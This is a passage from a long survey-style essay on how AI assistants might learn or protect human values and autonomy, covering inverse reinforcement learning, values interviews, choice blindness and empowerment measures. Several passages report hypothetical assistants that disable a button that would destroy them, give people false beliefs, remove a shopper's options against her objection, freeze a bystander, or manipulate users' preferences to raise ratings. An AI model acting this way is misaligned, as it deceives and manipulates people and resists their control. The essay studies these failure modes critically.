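A forbidden square can represent "never", but not T's requirement of at least 3 in total. Shah and colleagues also note that the method can't represent a limit that people usually respect but occasionally break.

The method would work especially badly for the woman in the town with three exits. She values the roads to the lake, the market and the quarry, but uses none of them. Nobody in the data visits any of the three destinations, so the algorithm might treat them as forbidden. If it did, it would still predict all her holidays correctly, but an assistant relying on it would have no reason to renew her permits.

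## Would a richer representation of values do better?

The woman with the permits could correct that mistake by saying that she wants to be able to get to the lake even if she never goes. None of the learners described so far could use that statement, because they store her values as scores for states, actions or features and leave out her reasons. Such gaps are common in alignment research. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for human values without defining those values.

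Some researchers think a learner should represent how a person's values depend on one another, or what she means by a word such as "freedom". Others want the learner to interview the person.

### Inferring one value from another

Behaviour shows only a small part of what anyone cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to show it. He uses the term "value generalisation problem" for the task of predicting such values from the few that people do show. Statistics can sometimes solve it. Spotify, for example, can predict whether someone will like a band she has never heard, because it has records of what many other people listen to. But no such records exist for new technologies or unprecedented disasters, and more capable machines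 will have to judge outcomes like these more often.

People make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because scorpions threaten health and almost everyone values health. He proposes that machines reason in the same way. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, a learner can infer that she values being vaccinated before she acts. If it sees her get the vaccine, it can also infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

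Sotala (2016) had already argued in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that a learner needs to know people's reasons to deal with new situations. For example, American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. The new rule allowed air travel and took away little that landowners cared about. A learner that had recorded only their preference for owning the air, and not the reasons for it, could not have worked this out.

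De Font-Reaulx turns the idea into a formula. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is its intrinsic value and the sum runs over the other outcomes xᵢ that it affects. (V here is the value of an outcome to a person, and not the value function of reinforcement learning.) In the simplest version,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) P(¬x | ¬o)]

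where ¬ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. The first bracket is what she expects if o happens and the second is what she expects if it doesn't. The probabilities should describe what would follow if someone brought o about. In a bad winter, more people get vaccinated and more people catch the flu, so a bare correlation could make the vaccine look harmful.

An option can have both kinds of value at once. Suppose a woman gives the open quarry road 1 point a year for its own sake. She would also lose 50 points if a flood trapped her in the town, and she puts the risk of that at 1% a year with the road open and 5% with it closed. Her expected loss from floods is therefore 0.5 points a year with the road open and 2.5 with it closed. The impact is the difference, 2 points, so the open road is worth 1 + 2 = 3 points a year to her.

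Another woman has the same beliefs but gives the road no intrinsic value and would lose 75 points if she were trapped. For her the impact is 0.75 × 4 = 3 points, so the road is also worth 3 points to her, and both women would pay up to that much for the permit. If the town then builds a second way out, so that the risk is 1% with or without the quarry road, the road is worth 1 point to the first woman and nothing to the second, so only the first would renew the permit at a fee of half a point.

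A learner with these numbers could also predict how much the women would value things they have never come across. If the quarry road were closed, a boat that cut the risk from 5% to 2% would be worth 1.5 points to the first woman and 2.25 to the second.

But this kind of inference doesn't extend to the intrinsic part of the value. The first woman's 1 point for the open road doesn't derive from anything else she wants, so a learner can't use the formula to tell whether she would also want a choice of doctors. De Font-Reaulx's examples, such as scorpions, the flu and catastrophes, all concern things that people want or fear because of what they lead to.

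### Is this more than a reward function with a map?

De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL researchers have overlooked this structure because they represent values with utility functions. A utility function can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. He thinks an IRL system that observed her getting the vaccine might infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

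But IRL can avoid that mistake if its transition function includes the effect of vaccines on the flu. The same is true of the quarry road. In a standard model, the woman who likes the road for its own sake expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points in a year with it open and −2.5 in a year with it closed, a difference of 3, as in the formula.

The usual equation for the value function gives "vaccinated" the same value whether or not Miriam was already immune, since her risk of flu afterwards is the same. De Font-Reaulx points out that his formula gives the vaccine no value to her if she was already immune, because it makes no difference to her risk. This better describes why people want things, but subtracting the value function for "not vaccinated" gives the same answer. He also grants that reinforcement learning with a world model has the basic tools to represent means and ends.

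His proposal therefore adds more to how a learner might use what it already knows than to what a model can express. Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the learner already knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake is the more likely explanation. This knowledge would also help in the case of the women and the quarry road, but someone still has to supply it, and the formula requires a belief for every link between outcomes.

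### What a word like "freedom" covers

A learner that wants to extend an intrinsic value to new cases needs to know what the person values about the old ones. Tan and colleagues think it should do this by learning her evaluative concepts. They borrow philosophy's distinction between thin and thick concepts. A thin concept, such as "better" or "preferred", ranks things without describing them. A thick concept, such as "beautiful", "healthy" or "patronising", both ranks and describes them. Someone who calls a navigation system patronising is describing how it treats the driver and objecting to it. A learner that understood the word could guess that a driver who objects to a patronising navigation system would also object to a doctor who hid some of her treatment options. It could not guess this from minutes of driving and kilometres of river.

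Tan and colleagues think that treating each concept as one more feature in a reward function would oversimplify, because applying a concept can take several steps of reasoning. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and then whether the action made it easier. Judging whether a choice was autonomous seems at least as complicated, since it depends on what else the person could have done and whether anyone pressured them.

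They propose modelling human decisions in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide.

1. Evaluate. The person scores or ranks her options separately under each concept that matters to her.
2. Commensurate. She weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, in a way that may depend on the context. The result is a ranking that may have gaps.
3. Decide. She chooses what to do given that ranking.

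Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. At the first stage, staying ranks higher on freedom and moving ranks higher on security. At the second, she may be unable to rank the two options overall. She still has to act, but the model doesn't treat her action as evidence of a fixed trade-off between freedom and security.

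The model also lets people differ either in how much of each value they think an option contains or in how they combine the values. L and T agree on how much autonomy and pleasure each option contains, but L adds the two up with fixed weights, while T insists on a minimum of autonomy. Multi-objective IRL, which has a separate reward for each value, is a special case of the model. Someone might also use different weights in different settings, and give up freedom for comfort on holiday but not in hospital. A learner that fitted one set of weights to both settings would get both wrong.

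In principle, a learner could run this model backwards to infer concepts from decisions. Tan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone carry enough information, and suggest adding what language models have learned about evaluative words from human writing. In 2024 they thought language models reasoned too unreliably to serve as models of people on their own. Language models have improved a lot since then, but a model that knows what a value means may still not act on it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that models state with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios, and finds that the two often don't match, even when the model reasons explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than intervening in the reasoning. The mismatch matters more for an assistant that has to respect someone's autonomy than for a learner that only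 has to recognise when it is at stake.

### What flexibility costs

A model that can represent more kinds of values can also explain the same behaviour in more ways. Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A simple explanation is that she likes apples more than oranges. But if her utility function can take any form, it might assign 1 point to buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges and 0 to any other sequence. That function fits her behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing about her next trip to the shop.

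The extra flexibility lets a utility function over whole histories represent the wish to keep a promise, which depends on what the person said earlier. A reward function that scores one step at a time can do this only if the designer adds the promise to the description of the state. Tan and colleagues conclude that every representation of preferences involves a trade-off between how much it can express, how well data can identify it, and how easy it is to compute with.

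Their three-stage model is relatively flexible. The woman who chose the town with three exits over the resort may count the exits and trade them against pleasure, care only about the lake, or insist on at least one way out. She may also find the two places impossible to compare and have picked one arbitrarily. A learner that allows for all these explanations will need more data than one that assumes a weighted sum, and some of them may remain impossible to distinguish however much data it has.

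Still, a simpler model can seem better identified than it is. After two choices, the learner that assumed a weighted sum predicted with certainty that T would accept (2, 20), and it was wrong. A learner that started with even odds between L's rule and T's would rightly have stayed at even odds, because both rules predict the first two choices. A single offer of (2, 20) would then have shown which rule T followed. In this case, the richer model needs one more observation but avoids a confident mistake.

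In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences are the overly flexible representation, because a preference ordering can include impulse purchases, addictions and passing fads along with a person's values. If someone puts her career ahead of her relationships, the ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They want "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values people should have, much as a grammar restricts which strings of words are sentences. Such restrictions make values easier to identify, but they make the answer more accurate only if they are correct. A definition of value that is too strict could exclude something a person cares about.

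A learner can also use evidence other than choices, such as the reasons people give. Choices between the town and the resort can't distinguish the woman who likes open roads for their own sake from the one who wants them only for possible outings, but asking one of them why the roads matter to her can help. If 40% of people who value the roads for their own sake would say so, and 20% of the others would say the same, that answer doubles the odds that she values them for their own sake. This is weak evidence, and asking her again every week would add little, because she would probably repeat any mistake.

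### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a method for asking people about their values. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects what she cherishes.

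People rarely talk about their values in this form, so a chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed them. It asked what they paid attention to when choosing. If they answered with a rule or a slogan, it asked what the rule was meant to protect, or about a time they had lived by the value, or about someone they admired. It then checked that their criteria weren't merely instrumental and wrote them up as a "values card", with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit their cards until they were satisfied.

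The cards show that a single word can cover several values. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards for "honesty": one about matching claims to evidence, one about avoiding misunderstanding, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Similarly, cards for "freedom" could distinguish having options from deciding for oneself.

They tried the method on 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT and said what ChatGPT should consider in replying. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third asked what weapons the 6 January rioters had used. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

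Participants also read stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, producing a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, under which being judged wiser than another value counted for more if that other value ranked highly. One of the winning values was "Informed Autonomy". It was the most common value in the 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one, appearing in 22% of them. It rose in the PageRank ranking as the researchers added arrows from more participants, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

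About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. These answers are useful evidence about autonomy in the sense of living by values one endorses, because what a person endorses depends partly on what she would say on reflection. They aren't evidence that the cards describe how people act. Participants were also saying how a chatbot should treat a stranger, which may have little to do with what they would give up for their own freedom.

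The test of whether the cards carry over to new situations is hard to interpret. Participants saw a mixture of cards and judged whether each would be wise to apply in their own scenario. They approved 38.2% of the cards written for that scenario and 38.3% of those written for other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. But the result would be the same if the cards were vague enough to suit almost any situation, or if participants were choosing more or less at random.

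### Do people know what they value?

An interview is only useful if people can report their values accurately, and there is a well-known reason to doubt that they can. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey about moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. 69% of participants missed at least one of the changes, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes the first experiment of this kind, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Participants pointed out the swap in only 13% of cases.

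A person could therefore sincerely explain why she values open roads while making up the explanation on the spot. But later work suggests that people register more than they report. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich et al., 2017) found that Argentine participants were less confident about answers the experimenters had changed, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Their voting intentions didn't change, unlike those of participants in an earlier Swedish study. An interviewer could perhaps ask people how confident they are in each answer and give less weight to the hesitant ones.

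Choice blindness also doesn't show that people are wrong about the choices they really made. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* tests whether they are, by comparing the weights people said they had given to each attribute of their options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies, which was better than decision scientists had expected. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. IRL tries to infer the same kind of weights, so asking people for them looks worthwhile, at least in simple settings like those in the experiments. But the woman may know that she gives weight to open roads without knowing why.

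Stated values may also differ from conduct. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) scores each person on ten values, first from a standard questionnaire and then from choices in everyday scenarios, which could help to measure the gap. Klingefjord and colleagues made no such comparison for their cards. A gap wouldn't always mean that the stated value was false. The driver who turns off at the casino every Friday and wishes she didn't would give an interviewer an answer that doesn't match her log. On Frankfurt's account of the will, that answer may reflect what she values better than the log does.

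### Reading values from conversation

A learner could infer a person's values from ordinary conversation instead of a formal interview. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people who had each chatted with a chatbot for a month. A language model used the chats to predict each person's answers to a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which has three questions for each of 19 values, answered on a scale from 1 to 6. The predictions matched people's own answers exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point 63.6% of the time. Two numbers chosen at random from the same scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time.

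The list includes pleasure, under the name of hedonism, and two values close to autonomy.

| Value | Answers within one point | Agreement beyond chance | Consistency of people's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to determine one's own actions | 73.0% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Hedonism | 65.1% | 0.33 | 0.80 |

Both measures in the right-hand columns have a maximum of 1. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, the model's ratings were usually close but no better than chance after correcting for lucky guesses. This is probably because both the model and nearly everyone surveyed rated this value highly, so the model would be right about people in general without distinguishing who cared more. The model also tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction. The errors may not come entirely from the model, since people's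 own three answers about each kind of freedom barely agreed with one another, while their answers about pleasure were far more consistent. In this small sample, autonomy looks harder to measure than pleasure, even when people are asked about it directly.

One participant had never talked about national security, and the model concluded that he didn't care about it, although he had rated it 5 out of 6. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. This kind of mistake would matter for the woman with the permits, because people probably don't talk much about options they take for granted. A learner that treats silence as indifference could overlook those options, just as the constraint-learning algorithm could treat unvisited places as forbidden.

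Talking to a chatbot can even change people's answers. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed text that the same models had written. Compared with the readers, those who had a conversation then gave personal values 0.31 to 0.43 points more priority relative to social ones. Most of the change was in values concerned with success and power, and it had largely disappeared by the next task. If every conversation shifts answers in the same direction, a learner can't remove the effect by interviewing people several times and averaging their answers.

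### Who chooses the vocabulary?

Schwartz's list has entries for acting freely and thinking freely, but none for having options that one never uses. The learner could know the woman's scores on this list without finding out that she wants the lake road open. Any list of values will have such gaps, and whoever writes the list decides where they are.

Klingefjord and colleagues leave the content of the cards open but fix their form, which also affects what gets recorded. Some participants began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended with a card about giving the girl chances to talk to mentors with more experience of life. A religious participant might object that obeying scripture was the value and that talking to mentors is only a means to it. Klingefjord and colleagues found no correlation between how ideological people's first answers were and whether they thought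 their final values expressed what they cared about. This is somewhat reassuring, though people may also accept a description of themselves because it is flattering.

Edelman and colleagues, who include Tan and all three researchers behind the cards, reply that learning from preferences needs a vocabulary too, because there are infinitely many comparisons a researcher could ask about. To find out whether someone has integrity, she has to ask about cases such as telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise under pressure, and she wouldn't know to ask about them unless she already had the concept of integrity. IRL has the same limitation, as the example of the missing side streets showed.

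This reply shows that nobody can avoid choosing a vocabulary, but some choices are easier to check than others. A wrong prediction can reveal a missing feature. Researchers could test values cards the same way, by using them to predict what people do when their options change. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", and the main study they cite in support of them is the one with 500 Americans.

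### Where one number is enough

Tan and colleagues criticise scalar rewards but think they work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. A reward function is also compact. Ranking 20 routes pair by pair takes 190 comparisons, which don't show where a new route would rank. A reward function with two weights, one for minutes and one for kilometres of river, can rank all 20 and any new route. Tan and colleagues say that any replacement should keep this advantage.

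The drive home shows that autonomy can matter even in a task as narrow as planning a trip. A single score that includes the side streets may be good enough for suggesting a route, because the driver can ignore the suggestion. It is a much worse basis for deciding whether the streets should stay open. She may be happy to give up a side street to save two minutes one evening, but not to lose it permanently to save two minutes on every trip.

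## Can an AI assistant protect a person's autonomy without learning how much they value it?

An assistant could keep side streets open for the driver without learning how much they matter to her. In cooperative IRL a robot tries to infer what a person wants, but several research groups have built assistants that instead try to increase her ability to get whatever she might want. Such an assistant wouldn't need to know whether the woman with the permits values open roads as an end or as a means, because it would renew the permits either way.

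### Measuring a person's control

The usual measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most that a person's choice of action could reveal about the state that follows:

E(s) = max over p of [ H(S′) − H(S′ | A) ]

Here A is her action, S′ is the state she ends up in after a fixed time, and p is any probability distribution over her actions. H measures uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. H(S′) is the uncertainty about where she will end up before we know her action, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it.

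The woman in the town can stay there or take a road to the lake, the market or the quarry. If she picks among the four at random, the uncertainty about where she will be is 2 bits. It falls to zero once we know her pick, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If the market and quarry roads close, her empowerment drops to 1 bit, and in the resort, which she can't leave, it is zero. If all three roads are open but a navigation system picks her destination and she can't overrule it, her actions no longer affect where she goes, so her empowerment is again zero. Empowerment therefore captures having options and also part of deciding for oneself.

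*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a robot can open four doors for someone. Door A is too small for her, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C gives her three possible outcomes, including staying where she is, which is 1.58 bits of empowerment. Opening A and D as well adds nothing. Unreliable results lower empowerment. If a taxi can take her to two places but goes to the wrong one on 10% of trips, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

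When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach. It has the same weakness as counting options, because a second car in another colour counts as much as a train.

### Assistants that don't infer goals

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it couldn't see which square she wanted to reach.

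| What the assistant did | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every possible square | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so the block stayed there. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem but was slower than an assistant with the right candidate goals.

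Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one whose reward included a bonus based on a rough estimate of empowerment. They rated their control over the craft higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

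In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) measure empowerment from the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible spread of actions. This "effective empowerment" is easier to estimate in complicated settings. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, their assistant scored 91 with a simulated partner, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the partner's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain average reward. But that average weights equally every reward function she might have, so it guarantees nothing about the one she does have.

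Using actual behaviour has a serious drawback for the woman in the town. She never takes the roads, so her action is always the same and carries no information. Her effective empowerment there is therefore zero whether the roads are open or closed, and an assistant that maximised it would have no reason to renew her permits.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a small language model that suggests code. The researchers cut programs off at random points and used a language model to judge how predictable the rest was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that was predictable enough, and to stop there. The programmer therefore gets help with routine code and makes the less obvious decisions herself.

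Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78% said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant's suggestions were about half as long, so people may have preferred it partly for its brevity. Brevity doesn't explain the whole difference, because in simulations an untrained assistant with an even tighter limit helped solve fewer problems.

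Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. That may suit routine code, but it is a poor rule for decisions people want to make themselves, such as the driver's choice of road.

### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define power by the goals a person could achieve:

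W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the goals g she might have, V(s, g) is the probability that she would achieve g if she pursued it, and ζ is a number above 1, which they set to 2. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, she can achieve any one of the four with probability ½, and her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. The measure therefore favours reliable options. It also counts roads she never uses, because V for the lake is the probability that she would get there if she tried.

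The assistant needs a model of the world, a list of possible goals, and a model of how she would act if she had each goal, including her habits and mistakes. It holds no beliefs about which goal she has and doesn't have to learn her reward. But Mindermann and Armstrong's argument about planners still applies, because the assistant has to know how she turns wants into actions, and behaviour alone doesn't determine that.

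Heitzig and Potham also assume that people plan for the worst thing the assistant might do, unless it has publicly ruled that out. They chose this assumption to give the assistant a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. For example, the assistant could label its buttons and then do what the labels say.

In a test of the approach, a locked door in a small grid separated a simulated person from her goal. The assistant didn't know her goal, which could have been any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This is a proof of concept with one simulated person and one door, and nobody has yet tested the measure with real people.

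Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive essentially the same formula from seven axioms and work out more of what it would lead an assistant to do, including when to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the assistant obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wanted is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when her answers differ, that chance rises to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it to 0.958, so the assistant asks once and then obeys.

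### Which options count, and for how much

One of the seven axioms is that power depends only on how achievable the goals are, not on what they are. This is a problem for the woman who gets 3 points from being able to reach the lake and nothing from being able to reach the market or the quarry. Suppose her assistant can renew either the lake permit or the other two. The lake permit gives her 1 bit of power and the other two give her 1.58 bits, so the assistant lets the lake permit lapse, and the town's value to her falls from 8 to 5.

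Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating those weights from her behaviour. This would bring back some value learning. It also might not help her, because the assistant would give little weight to the goal of visiting a lake if she never goes there.

Trading options against pleasure requires a weight too. Du and colleagues' assistant maximises an ordinary reward plus c times the person's empowerment. Suppose someone gets 5 points of pleasure in the town, where she has 2 bits of empowerment, and 7 at the resort, where she has none. The assistant sends her to the town if c is above 1. Someone who cares only about pleasure would want c to be zero, while the woman who gives each open road 1 point would want it to be about 1.5. So c is the weight on autonomy that IRL would have tried to learn, but here the designer picks it.

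Du and colleagues chose c by testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and keeping the one that produced the highest number of successful landings. When c was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A designer choosing c for an assistant that helps with someone's career has no similar measure of success to use.

The assistant could instead treat the person's options as a constraint, and pursue other aims only if her power never falls. Heitzig and Potham warn that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy. It can also be undesirable. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but we wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from having one.

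Heitzig and Potham's measure counts safety only through its effect on a person's future power. An injury would reduce what she could do later, so their assistant would give her a dangerous tool if it predicted that she almost certainly wouldn't hurt herself. The measure wouldn't count pain that left her abilities intact, unless freedom from pain was on the list of goals.

Paternalism can also return through the behavioural model. If a person follows the Boltzmann rule, her power is greatest when the number of options is about

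k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both at 2, a shopper has the most power when the shop offers about six jams. If it offers 24, she would often pick the wrong one, so she has 0.50 bits of power, compared with 1.09 if it offers six. An assistant that ran the shop would remove 18 of the 24 jams to increase her power, even if she objected.

The same reasoning leads the assistant to protect itself. In most of the cases Heitzig and Potham consider, it would leave people a button that pauses it but disable one that destroys it, because a destroyed assistant can't help them again. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the assistant would act this way only when doing so raises total human power. But a person who wants to decide for herself could reasonably object to both.

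An assistant that keeps one person's options open can reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in randomly generated grids. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of grids, depending on its abilities. One that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander in place, and often did when the user was nearby. An assistant that gave both people's empowerment equal weight helped the bystander in about half of the grids where she had lost empowerment, but it lowered the user's reward.

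### Wanting what is available

A person can have options and decide for herself yet still not live by values she endorses. One reason is that she may have stopped wanting what her circumstances put out of reach.

Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available through a process the person doesn't control or notice. Deliberately learning to enjoy what one has is different, in his view, because the person directs the change.

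Amartya Sen argues that people in lasting hardship often limit their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they live. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only about 2.5% of the widows, who were generally more deprived.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in India for less pay than the men and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that governments should secure a list of central capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whatever people currently say they want. The list protects people whose preferences have adapted to their circumstances, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Jayamma might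 also have wanted equal pay all along and judged protest pointless, in which case her preferences hadn't adapted.

Adaptive preferences can mislead even a learner that knows which options were open. Suppose the ring road closes for ten years and the driver comes to like the river. When the ring road reopens, she still takes the river road. The learner correctly infers that she prefers it, but her choices since the reopening don't show how she came to prefer it.

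### How an assistant can gain by changing preferences

An assistant rewarded for satisfying someone can either get her what she wants or change what she wants. Suppose a landslide closes the quarry road, and a woman who misses it rates each year 6 out of 10. She would give 9 if she had the road back, or if she stopped missing it. The assistant could get the road reopened, which takes three years, or persuade her within a year that the quarry is dull, so that she stops missing the road. Over five years, she would give ratings of 6, 6, 6, 9 and 9 if the road reopened, a total of 36. If she were persuaded, she would give 6 and then four 9s, a total of 42. An assistant that maximised her ratings would therefore deliberately stop her wanting the road instead of reopening it.

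*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases by letting a person's reward function depend on their state of mind, which the assistant can change. In its example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, showing him the theories at every step gives the same total as doing nothing after two steps and 800 points more after ten. Systems that recommend videos or articles have much the same incentive if they learn to maximise clicks over time.

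Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find problems with all of them.

- If Bob's preferences at each moment count, the system converts him.
- If only his final preferences count, converting him pays off even when the system plans a single step ahead.
- If only his initial preferences count, a Bob who starts as a conspiracy theorist has to stay one. Should he change his mind, the system would try to change it back.
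- If the system may do only what every state of mind he could reach rates at least as highly as doing nothing, then in Bob's case it may only do nothing.

Shorter planning horizons remove some incentives to influence people, but not all. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for the resulting loss of trust.

Later work studies this problem in language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn from people's preferences while influencing them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tests whether training on preferences rewards answers that could leave users with less control over their own lives. It generated several answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that a standard model of human preferences scored highest. Choosing from more answers didn't substantially raise or lower the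 rate of disempowering ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but the preference model still sometimes picked a disempowering answer over a harmless one, and its scores may reflect how satisfied people are at the time more than how the advice affects them later.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that the designer cap how far the preferences a person would probably have with the assistant can differ from those she would have under some baseline, both at each step and in total. This would rule out quickly talking the woman out of missing the quarry. It would also slow down an assistant that helped someone in Jayamma's position to see her pay as unfair. If she would have kept accepting low pay under the baseline, the cap protects a preference that hardship may have produced.

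### What open options can't settle

An assistant that maximises human power gains nothing from making people easier to please, because its score doesn't depend on whether they are pleased. It would have a reason to reopen the quarry road even after the woman had stopped missing it. Reopening the road would also make her later choices more informative. Elster argues that necessity can't shape a person's wish if she is free both to do the thing and not to do it. If she ignores the quarry for years after the road reopens, sour grapes becomes a less likely explanation, though a taste she acquired during the closure may have lasted.

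But the power measure covers all the goals a person might have, so her actual goal makes little difference to the assistant. If Bob could achieve as much after becoming a conspiracy theorist as he could before, converting him would not change his measured power, and the assistant would have no reason either to convert him or to avoid doing so. An assistant that used effective empowerment would be worse for people whose preferences have adapted, because options they have stopped using would no longer count.

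Keeping someone's options open can also conflict with the values they endorse. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. The driver who turns off at the casino every Friday but wishes she didn't might likewise ask her car to refuse that turn. Refusing the turn removes an option, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have a reason to reject her request, even though granting it would help her live by her own values. Heitzig and Potham's assistant might comply once she had confirmed the request, since being able to close off an option is also an ability. If she asks the car to allow the turn again the following Friday, counting her options won't settle which request it should follow.
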